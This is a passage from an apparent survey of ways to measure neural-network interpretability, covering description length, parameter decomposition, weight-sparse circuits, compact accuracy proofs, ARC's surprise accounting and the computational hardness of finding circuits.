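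Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on images of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of different sizes, all with the same reconstruction error, and compared their description lengths. The smallest dictionaries contained dots and fragments, and the largest contained nearly whole digits. A medium-sized dictionary gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This is encouraging, since a person would probably also describe a digit by its strokes, but the only evidence is how the features look.

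Counting bits can also show when to add a separate feature for a combination. Large dictionaries tend to split features, and one dictionary had dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. Suppose features A and B are each active on 10 per cent of tokens. Adding a third feature for "both A and B" always lowers the average number of active features, because one replaces two, but it doesn't always save bits. If A and B occur independently, stating which features are active takes 0.94 bits per token with two features and 0.95 with three. If they occur together on 8 per cent of tokens, the third feature reduces the number of bits per token from 0.94 to 0.69.

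*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies the same test to features of a vision model that come in small blocks instead of singly. At a fixed error, blocks gave a shorter description than single features for every dictionary size and number of active features tested. Blocks of two to four directions were best.

Besides a short code, Ayonrinde and colleagues require that a person can understand each feature separately and then add up the meanings. Otherwise the reader would have to learn how features interact, and 25,000 features form about 312 million pairs. But even a reader who understands every active feature knows only what the network represents at one layer. To predict the output, the reader also needs to know what the later layers do with that representation, which depends on the parameters.

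### Splitting up the parameters

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) describes a network's parameters themselves. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), splits them into parts that are each as large as the network. The parts must add up to the original parameters, and as few as possible should matter for any one input. Each part should also be simple, consisting mostly of zeros or simple patterns.

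They measure simplicity by rank. The weights between two layers form a grid, or matrix. The simplest kind of matrix, with rank one, is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, and the rank of any other matrix is how many of these it takes to build it. If there are C parts, the description length for an input x is

$$\sum_{c\ \text{used on}\ x}\big(\log_2 C+\alpha\,\mathrm{rank}(P_c)\big)$$

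where P_c is part c, with its rank added up over all layers. Naming a part takes log₂ C bits, and α is the number of bits used to state how much each rank-one piece matters.

This formula determines when two parts should count as one. With 1,024 parts and α = 8, a rank-one part takes 10 + 8 = 18 bits whenever the network uses it. Merging two rank-one parts gives a rank-two part, which takes 10 + 16 = 26 bits whenever the network uses either of them. Merging saves bits if the network uses both on more than 8/18, or 44 per cent, of the inputs where it uses at least one. A larger α raises this threshold, and with α = 0 all the parts merge back into the original network. The number of parts therefore depends on α, which the researcher chooses.

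The code also leaves out the numbers inside the parts, since it covers only the parts' names and how much they matter. Like the per-token figures for autoencoders, it applies only to a reader who already has the dictionary.

Parts can add up to the network without resembling its real mechanisms. Someone could invent a separate part for each input, built only to give the right answer there, and then add one last part to make the sum correct. Each input would need only one part, but the collection would be a lookup table. Braun and colleagues exclude this by requiring that removing any combination of the unused parts, completely or partly, leaves the output unchanged. The lookup table fails this test because any unused parts that remain interfere with the answer. Checking every combination would take too long, so APD only estimates how much each part matters.

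Braun and colleagues tested APD on tiny networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One network squeezes five inputs into two numbers and then recovers them, using a separate column of weights for each input. APD found the five columns almost exactly, though about 11 per cent too small. Another network computes 100 simple functions with only 50 units, so each unit contributes to several. APD found a part for each function, but some parts also computed a little of another function.

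APD needs a lot of memory, because every part is as large as the whole network, and it works only if the researcher guesses roughly how many parts each input uses. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) removed both problems. SPD uses only rank-one pieces, each within a single matrix. A small extra network estimates how important each piece is for an input, from 0 to 1. During training, SPD shrinks the pieces by random amounts, shrinking the unimportant ones most, and penalises any change in the output. A second penalty keeps the importance estimates low. On the five-input network, SPD found the columns at almost exactly the right size.

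The two methods gave different results for the network that computes 100 functions. APD split the network's output matrix into about 100 parts, one per function. SPD found a single block of rank 50 that the network uses as a whole on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's result was wrong because of a badly chosen setting. Both methods search for a short description of the same small network, so their different results show how hard it is to know whether a description is the shortest.

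### Decomposing a language model

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied SPD to GPT-2 and found pieces that correspond to concepts such as golf and basketball. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed a whole language model for the first time. The model had four layers and 67 million parameters, and the decomposition covered the 28 million outside its vocabulary tables. The paper's new method, VPD, shrinks the unimportant pieces at random, but also searches for the combination of changes that does the most damage and trains the decomposition to withstand it.

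The result has 9,972 working pieces, of which the model uses an average of 205 at each position in a text. Naming one piece takes 13.3 bits, so listing 205 takes about 2,700 bits, the length of a short paragraph. Describing the pieces themselves takes much more, because each consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on its matrix. Together they contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the matrices they describe. VPD therefore greatly reduces how much of the network a person must examine for one input, but it may not shorten the description of the whole network.

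The decomposition also loses some accuracy. The original model's average penalty for wrong predictions is 2.71. The penalty is 2.72 with all the pieces present, but it rises to 2.94 with only the pieces that VPD marks as important, which is about where the original model was after 12 per cent of its training. The decomposition also withstands only a limited search for supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal damages the output. After 20 steps of searching, the altered model still produces text that makes some sense, but after 320 steps the search finds removals that change the output drastically.

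Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness may be the wrong goal, since a harmful combination matters little if nobody would ever try it. They suggest asking which pieces people will want to remove and which inputs people care about. This amounts to specifying a question set. They also propose training one decomposition to provide descriptions at several levels of detail, from a short list of the most important pieces to a long, exact one. These descriptions would give the curve of length against error, at least in this language. As a first practical test, they edited a single piece by hand to change which emoticons the model predicts.

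*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) tries a related method on larger models. The method uses a network's activity to guide how it splits the network's parameters, and it gets higher localisation scores than variants of VPD on GPT-2, Gemma 2 and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.

All these methods shorten the list of parameters in use, but that doesn't necessarily shorten an explanation of the computation. Two descriptions can name the same number of pieces even if the pieces interact in more complicated ways in one of them. Bushnaq and colleagues call the length of the parameters a proxy, and say that nobody has a principled general measure of how simple a piece's computation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes virtues for judging explanations of networks, also calls the right measure of simplicity an open question.

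### Training networks to have small circuits

A developer can also try to build a network that is easy to describe from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then has only a few connections, which discourages spreading a concept over many units.

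They measured description length by the size of a circuit. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a program, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of units and channels that still performed well when they froze everything else at its average value. Circuit size is the number of nonzero weights, or edges, between the members of this set. At the same task performance, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

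The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. In a network with a billion possible connections, identifying one takes about 30 bits and specifying its weight perhaps 8 more, so the circuit's nine edges take about 340 bits. The English description above takes several times as many bits but is far easier to use.

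Another circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. The model measures how deeply the lists are nested by detecting opening brackets and averaging over all the text so far. Anyone who knows this can predict two mistakes. In a very long nested list, the average should fall too low, causing the model to use only one closing bracket. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average, causing the model to use two closing brackets when one is correct. Gao and colleagues tested both cases, and the model made both mistakes.

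This is the most direct evidence from any of these methods that a short description of a network's insides can help people predict it on unusual inputs. The evidence is limited because the readers were the researchers themselves, who spent about a day on each of three circuits chosen because they looked simple, and there was no comparison group without the explanation. Each circuit also explains only one task, and only some nodes have the same meaning in ordinary code as in the task.

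Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability, so the same sentence about averaging predicts a mistake in both kinds of model, even though circuits in ordinary models are much larger. Under the formula for transparency, the 16-fold difference applies when explanations have to be circuits, but the difference may be much smaller if they can be in English, at least for this task.

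Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. Forcing more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is more capable and has smaller circuits, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping circuits small. They call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, and concede that very capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models.

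### Adding the cost of human concepts

Gauderis and colleagues separately count the work of relating a network's parts to ideas a person already has, which none of these lengths includes. They describe a network as a diagram of boxes joined by wires, in which each box stands for a function. An interpretation describes every box in human terms. Each description must agree with what its box does, and the descriptions, combined according to the wiring, must agree with the behaviour of the whole network. Each description must also be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct the box's function to within a tolerance, which excludes descriptions such as "a mathematical function" that are true of every box.

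The compositional description length of a model M with interpretation I is

$$L(M,I)=\underbrace{L(D)+\sum_f L(f)}_{\text{representation}}+\underbrace{L_{\text{int}}(M,I)}_{\text{interpretation}}$$

The representation cost is the number of bits needed to describe the diagram D and the function f in each box. It depends only on the model and the code, so a computer can calculate it. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to explain how those functions translate into human terms. It depends on the reader and is higher the more the network's concepts differ from the reader's own.

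Gauderis and colleagues calculate how many bits it takes to represent a small classifier that takes 64 inputs and identifies an animal and its colour. They count 8 bits for each parameter and 16 for each box or wire. The animal and colour calculations share an intermediate result in the second version below and are separate in the third.

| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
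| One large box | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Several boxes, shared result | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Several boxes, separate calculations | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The constants can reverse the direction of the change, although Gauderis and colleagues say that their exact values matter less than the direction. If each box or wire took 80 bits instead of 16, the three totals would be 2,288, 2,464 and 2,320, and the single large box would have the shortest description. The more bits a code uses for wiring, the more it favours a few complicated parts over many simple ones.

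A diagram with enough boxes could also have more wiring than anyone could follow. To show that this needn't happen, Gauderis and colleagues cite a theorem that every function a computer can calculate efficiently can be built from small functions of a few variables. The number of these small functions grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the size of the problem, but a diagram that satisfies the theorem can still have a million boxes.

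#### The upper bound

The main theorem says that the shortest description of the explanation is never longer than the compositional description length. The proof takes two steps. Anyone who has the boxes and the wiring can work out what the whole model does, so a description of the model's behaviour needs no more bits than the representation cost. Anyone who also has the method of translation can turn that behaviour into the explanation, which adds no more than the interpretation cost. In the same way, a French translation of a book can't contain more information than the English original together with complete instructions for translating it. (Strictly, the bound also needs a few bits to say how to combine the pieces.)

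An upper bound can be far too high, as it is for a large network trained on parity. Lowering the bound also doesn't necessarily shorten the explanation. If someone compresses a model without changing its behaviour, and translates that behaviour into human terms in the same way, the explanation of the whole stays the same. Compression leaves fewer steps between the model and the explanation, which may help whoever has to find or check the explanation, but it doesn't make the system more transparent to someone who only receives the explanation.

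#### When compression helps

As before, compression has to save at least as many bits in representation as it adds in interpretation. Separating the two calculations in the animal classifier saves 1,824 − 1,744 = 80 bits, or about 11 characters of English. Needing one more short word to explain the new parts would cancel half of that saving. Gauderis and colleagues argue that separating the calculations doesn't make them harder to interpret, which is plausible, but they don't measure it.

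Gauderis and colleagues add that compression always helps when the code is comonotonic, meaning that it ranks models in the same order as people's difficulty in interpreting them. A model with a shorter description is then never harder to interpret, so any compression reduces the description length without increasing the difficulty of interpretation, and the total of the two must fall.

The proof is short because the condition already assumes most of the conclusion. Choosing such a code requires knowing which of two models people find harder to interpret, which the measure was supposed to help determine. Gauderis and colleagues suggest favouring models with few connections, few dimensions or a clear hierarchy, because they expect people to find these easier. They don't test this on readers, and they acknowledge that the code in their worked example isn't comonotonic. Different readers may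 also need different codes, since a matrix of rank one might be easier than a list of exceptions only for someone who knows linear algebra.

Such a code rests on a belief that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory optimism. In its strong form, this is the belief that people can understand everything important about how an intelligent system behaves, and in its weak form, that they can understand most of it. Both forms apply only to systems whose knowledge belongs to a class of explanations that Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for later work to define. They regard the weak form as essential to research on interpreting networks, and think researchers should consider changing direction if someone refutes it.

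Gauderis and colleagues say that if the principle fails for some model, a comonotonic code will reveal this, because no compression will succeed. But that inference depends on the code. With an ordinary code, compression could succeed and still produce parts that nobody understands, or it could fail because the code can't express a regularity that a person would notice at once.

Lage and colleagues found that readers were faster when rules spelled out a recurring idea each time than when the rules defined it once. A code that rewards defining the idea once would have given the shorter length to the rules that slowed readers down. To test a code for neural networks, researchers would need to give people two decompositions of the same network and check whether the one with the shorter code also requires less explanation before people can predict what the network does.

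## Proofs and surprise accounting

A computer can test an explanation of a network without human readers if the explanation leads to a claim the computer can check. Two measures that work this way judge an explanation by how well it accounts for one fact about the network, usually its accuracy. Both also involve a kind of length, since one counts the steps in a proof and the other counts bits of surprise.

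### Proving that a network is accurate

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with 8,320 parameters, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs.

They then proved lower limits on the networks' accuracy. Each proof has a program that calculates a limit from a network's parameters, an argument that the program never overstates the accuracy, and a record of running the program. The record is by far the longest part, so they measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the record. The longest proof runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy. The shortest proves only that the accuracy is at least 0 per cent, which is true of any network.

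The proofs in between use knowledge of how the networks work. Each network has one attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller number and copies the numbers it attends to, so 21 outweighs 20 if the input contains both. The network blends the numbers in proportion to their weights, so its answers on some inputs can be proved from its answers on others. For example, if the network picks 40 from every input that ends in 7 and otherwise contains only 40s and 10s, or only 40s and 25s, it must also pick 40 from the input 10, 40, 25, 7. A proof can therefore skip every input with four different numbers.

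| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Time at one operation a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ | 4.5 million years |
| Skips inputs with four different numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 13 months |
| Also groups the smaller numbers together | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 24 days |
| The same, without an averaging trick | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 24 days |

A shorter proof gives a weaker guarantee because it has to count an input as wrong unless it can rule out a mistake, and it can rule out fewer mistakes. The last two rows show that the guarantee also depends on mathematical skill. To save work, the proof takes the worst case of two quantities separately, although both depend on the same number. It therefore allows for impossible cases in which that number has two values at once. Separating out the average of one quantity first reduces the resulting loss, and this doubled the guarantee while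 barely lengthening the proof.

Gross and colleagues also counted the values that someone would have to look up after accepting what a proof assumes about the network's structure. The longest proof leaves about a billion, because the network gives 64 scores for each of its 16.8 million inputs. The proof that skips inputs leaves about 16,000, and the shortest useful proofs leave 4,000 to 8,000. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer values unexplained. This is partly a result of how the proofs work, since a proof that treats part of the network as a table has to check the table's entries. Even the lowest count is about half the number of parameters in the network, so the proofs mostly shorten the work of checking the network rather than its description.

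A comparison between networks is better evidence that understanding matters. Several proofs assume that attention depends only on how large a number is, which is nearly true of every network, though closer to true for some. Among equally long proofs, the guarantee was tighter for networks that fit the assumption more closely. Under the strategy with the clearest trend, the closeness of fit accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the guarantees.

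The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. If a proof simplifies several matrices and nobody knows how the errors combine, its bound has to allow for the worst combination. For one product of matrices, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

### Later proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to settle a disagreement between two published explanations of the same kind of network. The networks take two ways of rearranging five objects and output the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so 14,400 possible inputs. When they turned one of the earlier explanations into a proof, it could not guarantee accuracy above 0 per cent for any of the 100 networks they trained. Their own explanation uses a symmetry,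 which lets the proof check an idealised version of the network with a single run and then calculate a limit on how far the real network can differ from it. This proof guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks and took about a third of the time needed to try every input.

For roughly half the networks, the new proof also guaranteed nothing. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues investigated these failures and found that many of the networks didn't work as they had described, which they would not otherwise have noticed. But they warn that a poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof can lose some of what it gets right. The explanation that scored 0 per cent, for example, does describe real features of the networks.

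In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59. Others had explained most of such a network but treated one layer as a black box, running every input to see what came out. Yip and colleagues found that this layer estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one for each unit. They could then use the sizes of the rectangles to calculate an upper limit on the layer's error, without running all 3,481 inputs. They counted a limit as meaningful if it was smaller than the quantity the layer was estimating, which is a modest standard.

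People had to write all these proofs by hand, for each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how one could in principle generate a proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses a single list of features for many layers. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the errors were small enough for a meaningful guarantee within a single layer, but not for one about the whole model. These errors arise when several features act on the same unit. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30 to 60 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the model's activity. This should reduce the errors, but it is still far from enough to prove something about a language model.

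### Explanations that guarantee nothing

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that helped fund Gross and colleagues' work, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, which Jacob Hilton wrote in 2024, argues that proof is too strict a standard. A proof has to rule out every harmful interaction between parts of a network, including ones that could only happen by coincidence, and it is hard to prove that there is no pattern. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, but anyone who treats the digits as random will predict it.

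ARC wants to allow this kind of reasoning. A heuristic explanation is a best guess based on the assumption that there is no structure except what somebody has pointed out. Pointing out more structure can overturn the guess. ARC applied the idea to the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, and its estimates were much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were.

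Since a heuristic explanation guarantees nothing, it needs a different kind of score. ARC's method, surprise accounting, adds two quantities:

$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The surprise of the explanation measures, in bits, the coincidences it relies on, meaning facts about the network that could easily have been otherwise. The surprise given the explanation is the surprisal of the network's behaviour for someone who knows the explanation. An explanation is better when the sum of these two quantities is lower.

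### The circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The eight inputs feed into two halves, each with seven AND or OR gates, and a final gate combines the results. The NOT gates seem to be scattered at random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values.

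With no explanation, each output is as likely to be FALSE as TRUE, so 256 TRUEs carry 256 bits of surprise.

Someone might then notice that the final gate is an OR. It could have been an AND, so specifying this takes 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so each output now has log₂(4/3), or about 0.415, bits of surprise, and all 256 have 106.25 bits in total.

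The next pattern is in the NOT gates. Every connection in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. Where the eight inputs enter, exactly one connection in each pair has a NOT gate. In the seven later pairs, either both have one or neither does. Stating these 15 facts takes 15 bits. They imply that the two halves tend to produce opposite values, but this tendency weakens by half with each layer as long as the AND and OR gates seem random. The correlation is −1 at the inputs and only −0.125 at the final gate. This raises the chance of TRUE from 75 to about 78 per cent, which reduces the surprise by barely enough to offset the 15 bits.

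Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Describing this takes 7 bits, one for each of the seven pairs, and completes the explanation. "Not both A and B" means the same as "not A, or not B", so swapping the gates and reversing the inputs reverses a circuit's output. The two halves therefore always have opposite outputs, and the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

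| Pattern noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| NOT gates as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| AND and OR gates as well | 23 | 0 | 23 |

A total of 23 bits means only one in 2²³ random circuits of this shape, or about one in 8.4 million, would have all these patterns. Hilton had built the top half at random, copied its opposite into the bottom half, and joined the two with an OR gate. The 23 coincidences are exactly the choices fixed by that procedure, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation. ARC generalizes this idea by counting an explanation as complete if its total surprise is as low as the number of bits of selection that went into producing the behaviour.

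The standard also covers systems that have no pattern. A lookup table is a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total, as with the random table of coin tosses.

### Explaining the circuit or replacing it

Surprise accounting closely resembles MDL, since both add the bits needed to state a hypothesis to the bits needed to specify what it leaves unexplained. Hilton responds that they solve different problems. If the data are 256 TRUEs, MDL selects the simplest model that fits them, which outputs TRUE whatever its input. That model is much simpler than the circuit, but it doesn't explain why the circuit behaves as it does. Surprise accounting takes the circuit as given and evaluates explanations of its behavior.

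The formula for transparency gives the same result as MDL here. To predict the circuit's output, a reader needs only the sentence "It always outputs TRUE", not the pattern of gates. The pattern becomes useful if the reader must also predict what happens when somebody swaps a gate, or if there are too many input combinations to test. For a similar circuit with 100 inputs, testing could show only that it nearly always outputs TRUE, but the pattern would show that it always does.

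Hilton concedes that the bit counts depend on an arbitrary choice of reference class, the set of circuits that might have occurred. Noticing the final OR gate adds 1 bit to the total because, in the class he uses, every such gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR. If all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely, the final gate would add 4 bits and so would each of the seven matching pairs, making the total 47 instead of 23. If the class contained only circuits built by Hilton's procedure, the total would be 0. Explanation length has the same problem, because it depends on the chosen language. ARC would like to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, but Hilton said that the basic problem was unresolved.

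### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of tiny networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. In ARC's sense, explaining one of these networks means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its parameters instead of testing it on examples.

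The smallest network has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 times. ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions, and within each region the network compares the two numbers using a simple weighted difference. The explanation takes 14 bits for the signs of the 10 parameters and the rough sizes of four of them, 4 bits for which weight is larger in four of the regions, and 22 bits for the weights being equal to within one part in 2,048 in the other two. The total is 40 bits, compared with 320 for the parameters themselves at 32 bits each. The resulting estimate of the error rate is very close to the measured rate.

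ARC considers this a full understanding, because 40 bits is plausibly how much selection went into the network during training. But nobody has measured that amount, so the conclusion depends partly on judgement.

The explanation requires checking the regions one by one, and the number of regions grows exponentially with a network's depth. For a network with 32 parameters and three input numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks and says that it "more-or-less" understands the result. It has not succeeded with a network that has 432 parameters and ten input numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Researchers worked out what five of that network's 16 units do, such as keeping track of the largest number so far, and used the idea to build a 22-unit network by hand that is 99 per cent accurate. But most of the original network's other units have too many connections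 to analyse in this way, and the errors in the approximations add up.

ARC has therefore set the easier target of estimating the network's accuracy from its parameters at least as precisely as random testing does with the same amount of computing. Running the 432-parameter network on 10,000 random lists takes about 29 million multiplications and typically gives its accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points. ARC would regard matching that precision with the same amount of computing as a major breakthrough. In the August talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described networks of this size as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

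Untrained networks are much easier to analyze. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of networks with about 328,000 random parameters. Their method starts with the averages and correlations of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, without running any inputs through the network. In some cases, random testing would have needed over 100 times as much computing to be equally accurate, and the method's advantage grew for rarer events. The method suits random parameters because they contain no structure that it could miss. Training adds structure, which someone has to find before the method can account for it.

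ARC currently guesses that one should describe the structure by compression. For AlphaZero, one might start with the short training recipe, add a longer program that produces the same network in less time, then one that is longer and faster still, and so on. But ARC says that it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of this kind, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

### A score without a reader

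Removing the reader solves several problems in the experiments with people and language models. Practice and prior knowledge can't affect the score, and neither can an explanation's persuasiveness, which misled some of Hong and Roth's volunteers. In the kind of proof Wu, Jaburi and colleagues use, the program must give a valid limit whatever explanation it receives, so a false explanation can only weaken the guarantee. A computer could also search for explanations that score well, as ARC hopes to do while a network is training. Reasoning from the parameters might also reveal failures too rare to appear in any test.

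But such a search need not find explanations that people can understand. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for an explanation that also has roughly a trillion parameters. A former ARC researcher wrote that no human would understand these explanations, and that they were meant for other programs to use. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'". Proofs can also be hard for people to understand, since a person would need 24 days just to follow the arithmetic of the 70 per cent guarantee in the table.

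These measures can also disagree with the formula for transparency about the same network. The short sentence "It outputs the position of the second-largest number" lets a person predict the 432-parameter network's output correctly 95.3 per cent of the time, so the network is very transparent at a tolerance of 5 per cent. ARC counts the network as unexplained, because the sentence describes what it was trained to do and gives no reason, based on its parameters, to think that it does so. But even if someone deduced the figure of 95.3 per cent from the parameters alone, a reader couldn't tell from it which lists the network gets wrong.

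## Whether the definition makes transparency measurable

The claim "this model is transparent" becomes testable only once somebody has filled in every blank in the formula. A complete claim has this form:

> Given an n-word explanation and time t, these readers predicted the system's answers to this question set with accuracy a, compared with accuracy b for similar readers without the explanation.

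Suppose a bank uses a model to accept or refuse loan applications. An auditor recruits 200 loan officers who have never worked with the model and splits them at random into two groups. One group gets a 60-word explanation to keep and ten minutes to study it. The other group spends the ten minutes studying a blank application form. Everyone then has 30 seconds to predict the model's decision on each of 40 applications, which the auditor has drawn at random from last year's. Nobody may use a computer. The officers with the explanation predict 88 per cent of the decisions correctly, and the others predict 64 per cent.

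The claim can be shown to be wrong, because another auditor could repeat this test and get a different answer. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the gain of 24 points has a margin of error of about 3. In the formula, the model's explanation needs at most 60 words at a tolerance of 12 per cent, or about 2,500 bits at six characters a word and 7 bits a character.

The formula has a single reader R, but the auditor in the example tested a group of officers. An average of 88 per cent could mean that every officer scored about 88, or that half scored 100 and half scored 76. In the second case the explanation fails for half of its readers, so the claim should also include the number of readers who stayed within the tolerance.

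### A curve instead of a single figure

Suppose the auditor tests explanations of several lengths, for this model (A) and for a rival (B).

| Length of explanation | Accuracy on model A | Accuracy on model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 64% |
| 20 words | 85% | 66% |
| 60 words | 88% | 75% |
| 200 words | 89% | 93% |
| 600 words | 90% | 97% |

Model A looks more transparent with a 60-word explanation, but model B does with 200 words. Model A might have one main rule and many exceptions that nobody has managed to summarise. Model B might follow a procedure with several steps, which doesn't help people predict its output until they know most of the steps. A customer who accepts a 15 per cent error rate needs only a 20-word explanation of model A. An inspector who accepts only 5 per cent can use the 600-word explanation of model B but has no adequate explanation of model A. No single row of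 the table contains the information they both need. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends comparing explanations of neural networks with a similar curve, which plots accuracy against simplicity.

Measuring a curve takes many participants. A person who has read the 20-word explanation can't forget it, so each cell in the table needs its own group, and ten groups of 100 require 1,000 loan officers. A measured curve can also dip, because a longer explanation may be worse, as the eight-feature apartment formula was. The formula for transparency uses the best explanation up to each length, so the auditor should plot the best result at that length or any shorter one.

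But picking the best result introduces an upward bias. If a developer tries 20 equally good explanations and measures each with a standard error of 1.5 points, the highest score will be almost 3 points too high on average. The developer should therefore test that explanation again with new readers and new questions.

### Upper limits without lower limits

The auditor's result sets only an upper limit on the length of the explanation that model A needs. A model may have a short explanation that nobody has found, and several results show how hard it can be to find one.

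Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied the search for a sufficient reason, which is a set of input features that determines the model's answer whatever the other features are. In their example, an automatic editor rejects a paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of its content. They compared decision trees, single units (a weighted sum and a threshold) and neural networks.

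| Task | Decision tree | Single unit | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change to an input that alters the answer | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Check that certain features are a sufficient reason | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| Count how many ways of filling in missing features give "yes" | Easy | Hard | Hard |

"Easy" means a known method solves the problem in time that grows only as a polynomial in the problem's size, such as its square or cube. "Hard" means nobody knows such a method and most computer scientists believe none exists. "Harder still" means no fast method is known even for someone who could solve standard hard problems, such as finding the shortest sufficient reason in a tree, in a single step.

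Barceló and colleagues propose calling one class of models more interpretable than another if such tasks are easier for the first class, though they don't claim this is the definitive meaning of "interpretable". This criterion measures how hard an explanation is to find, not how long it is, and the two don't always correspond. People regard small decision trees as among the most readable models, yet finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard for trees in general. For the parity system, the search is trivial because the smallest sufficient reason always contains all eight inputs, but we can't infer from this how short the parity sentence is.

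Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved similar results about the insides of networks. They call a set of units a sufficient circuit if it gives the network's own output when all the other units are switched off. A network with 1,000 units has about 10³⁰¹ such sets to check. Finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is computationally hard even for a single input, and harder still if the circuit must match the network on every input. The problem remains hard for shallow networks and small circuits. Settling for a circuit that is nearly the smallest doesn't help either because, on the usual assumptions, no fast method can guarantee to come within a fixed number of units of the smallest.

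Adolfi and colleagues did identify an easier task, which is to find a circuit that works and has at least one unit it can't work without, though it can also have any number of useless units. They suggest that a popular automatic method, which removes one component at a time, is good at finding such circuits, and that this is why its results vary so much.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy example of how such a search gets stuck. A circuit has two inputs and outputs the parity of six components. One component copies the second input, two copy the first input and so cancel each other out, and the remaining three together cancel out as well. The output therefore always equals the second input. Suppose the search has already discarded those last three. Removing any one of the other components now changes the output, so the search stops, even though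 the component that copies the second input is enough by itself.

#### What the hardness results leave open

These results apply to methods that must succeed in every case. A researcher who finds a short explanation by luck or insight can still use it. Trained networks may also be easier to explain than the worst case, though Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far is against this. They don't want their results to discourage anyone, and they point out that for single inputs, researchers can translate the search into a standard logic problem that existing programs often solve well in practice.

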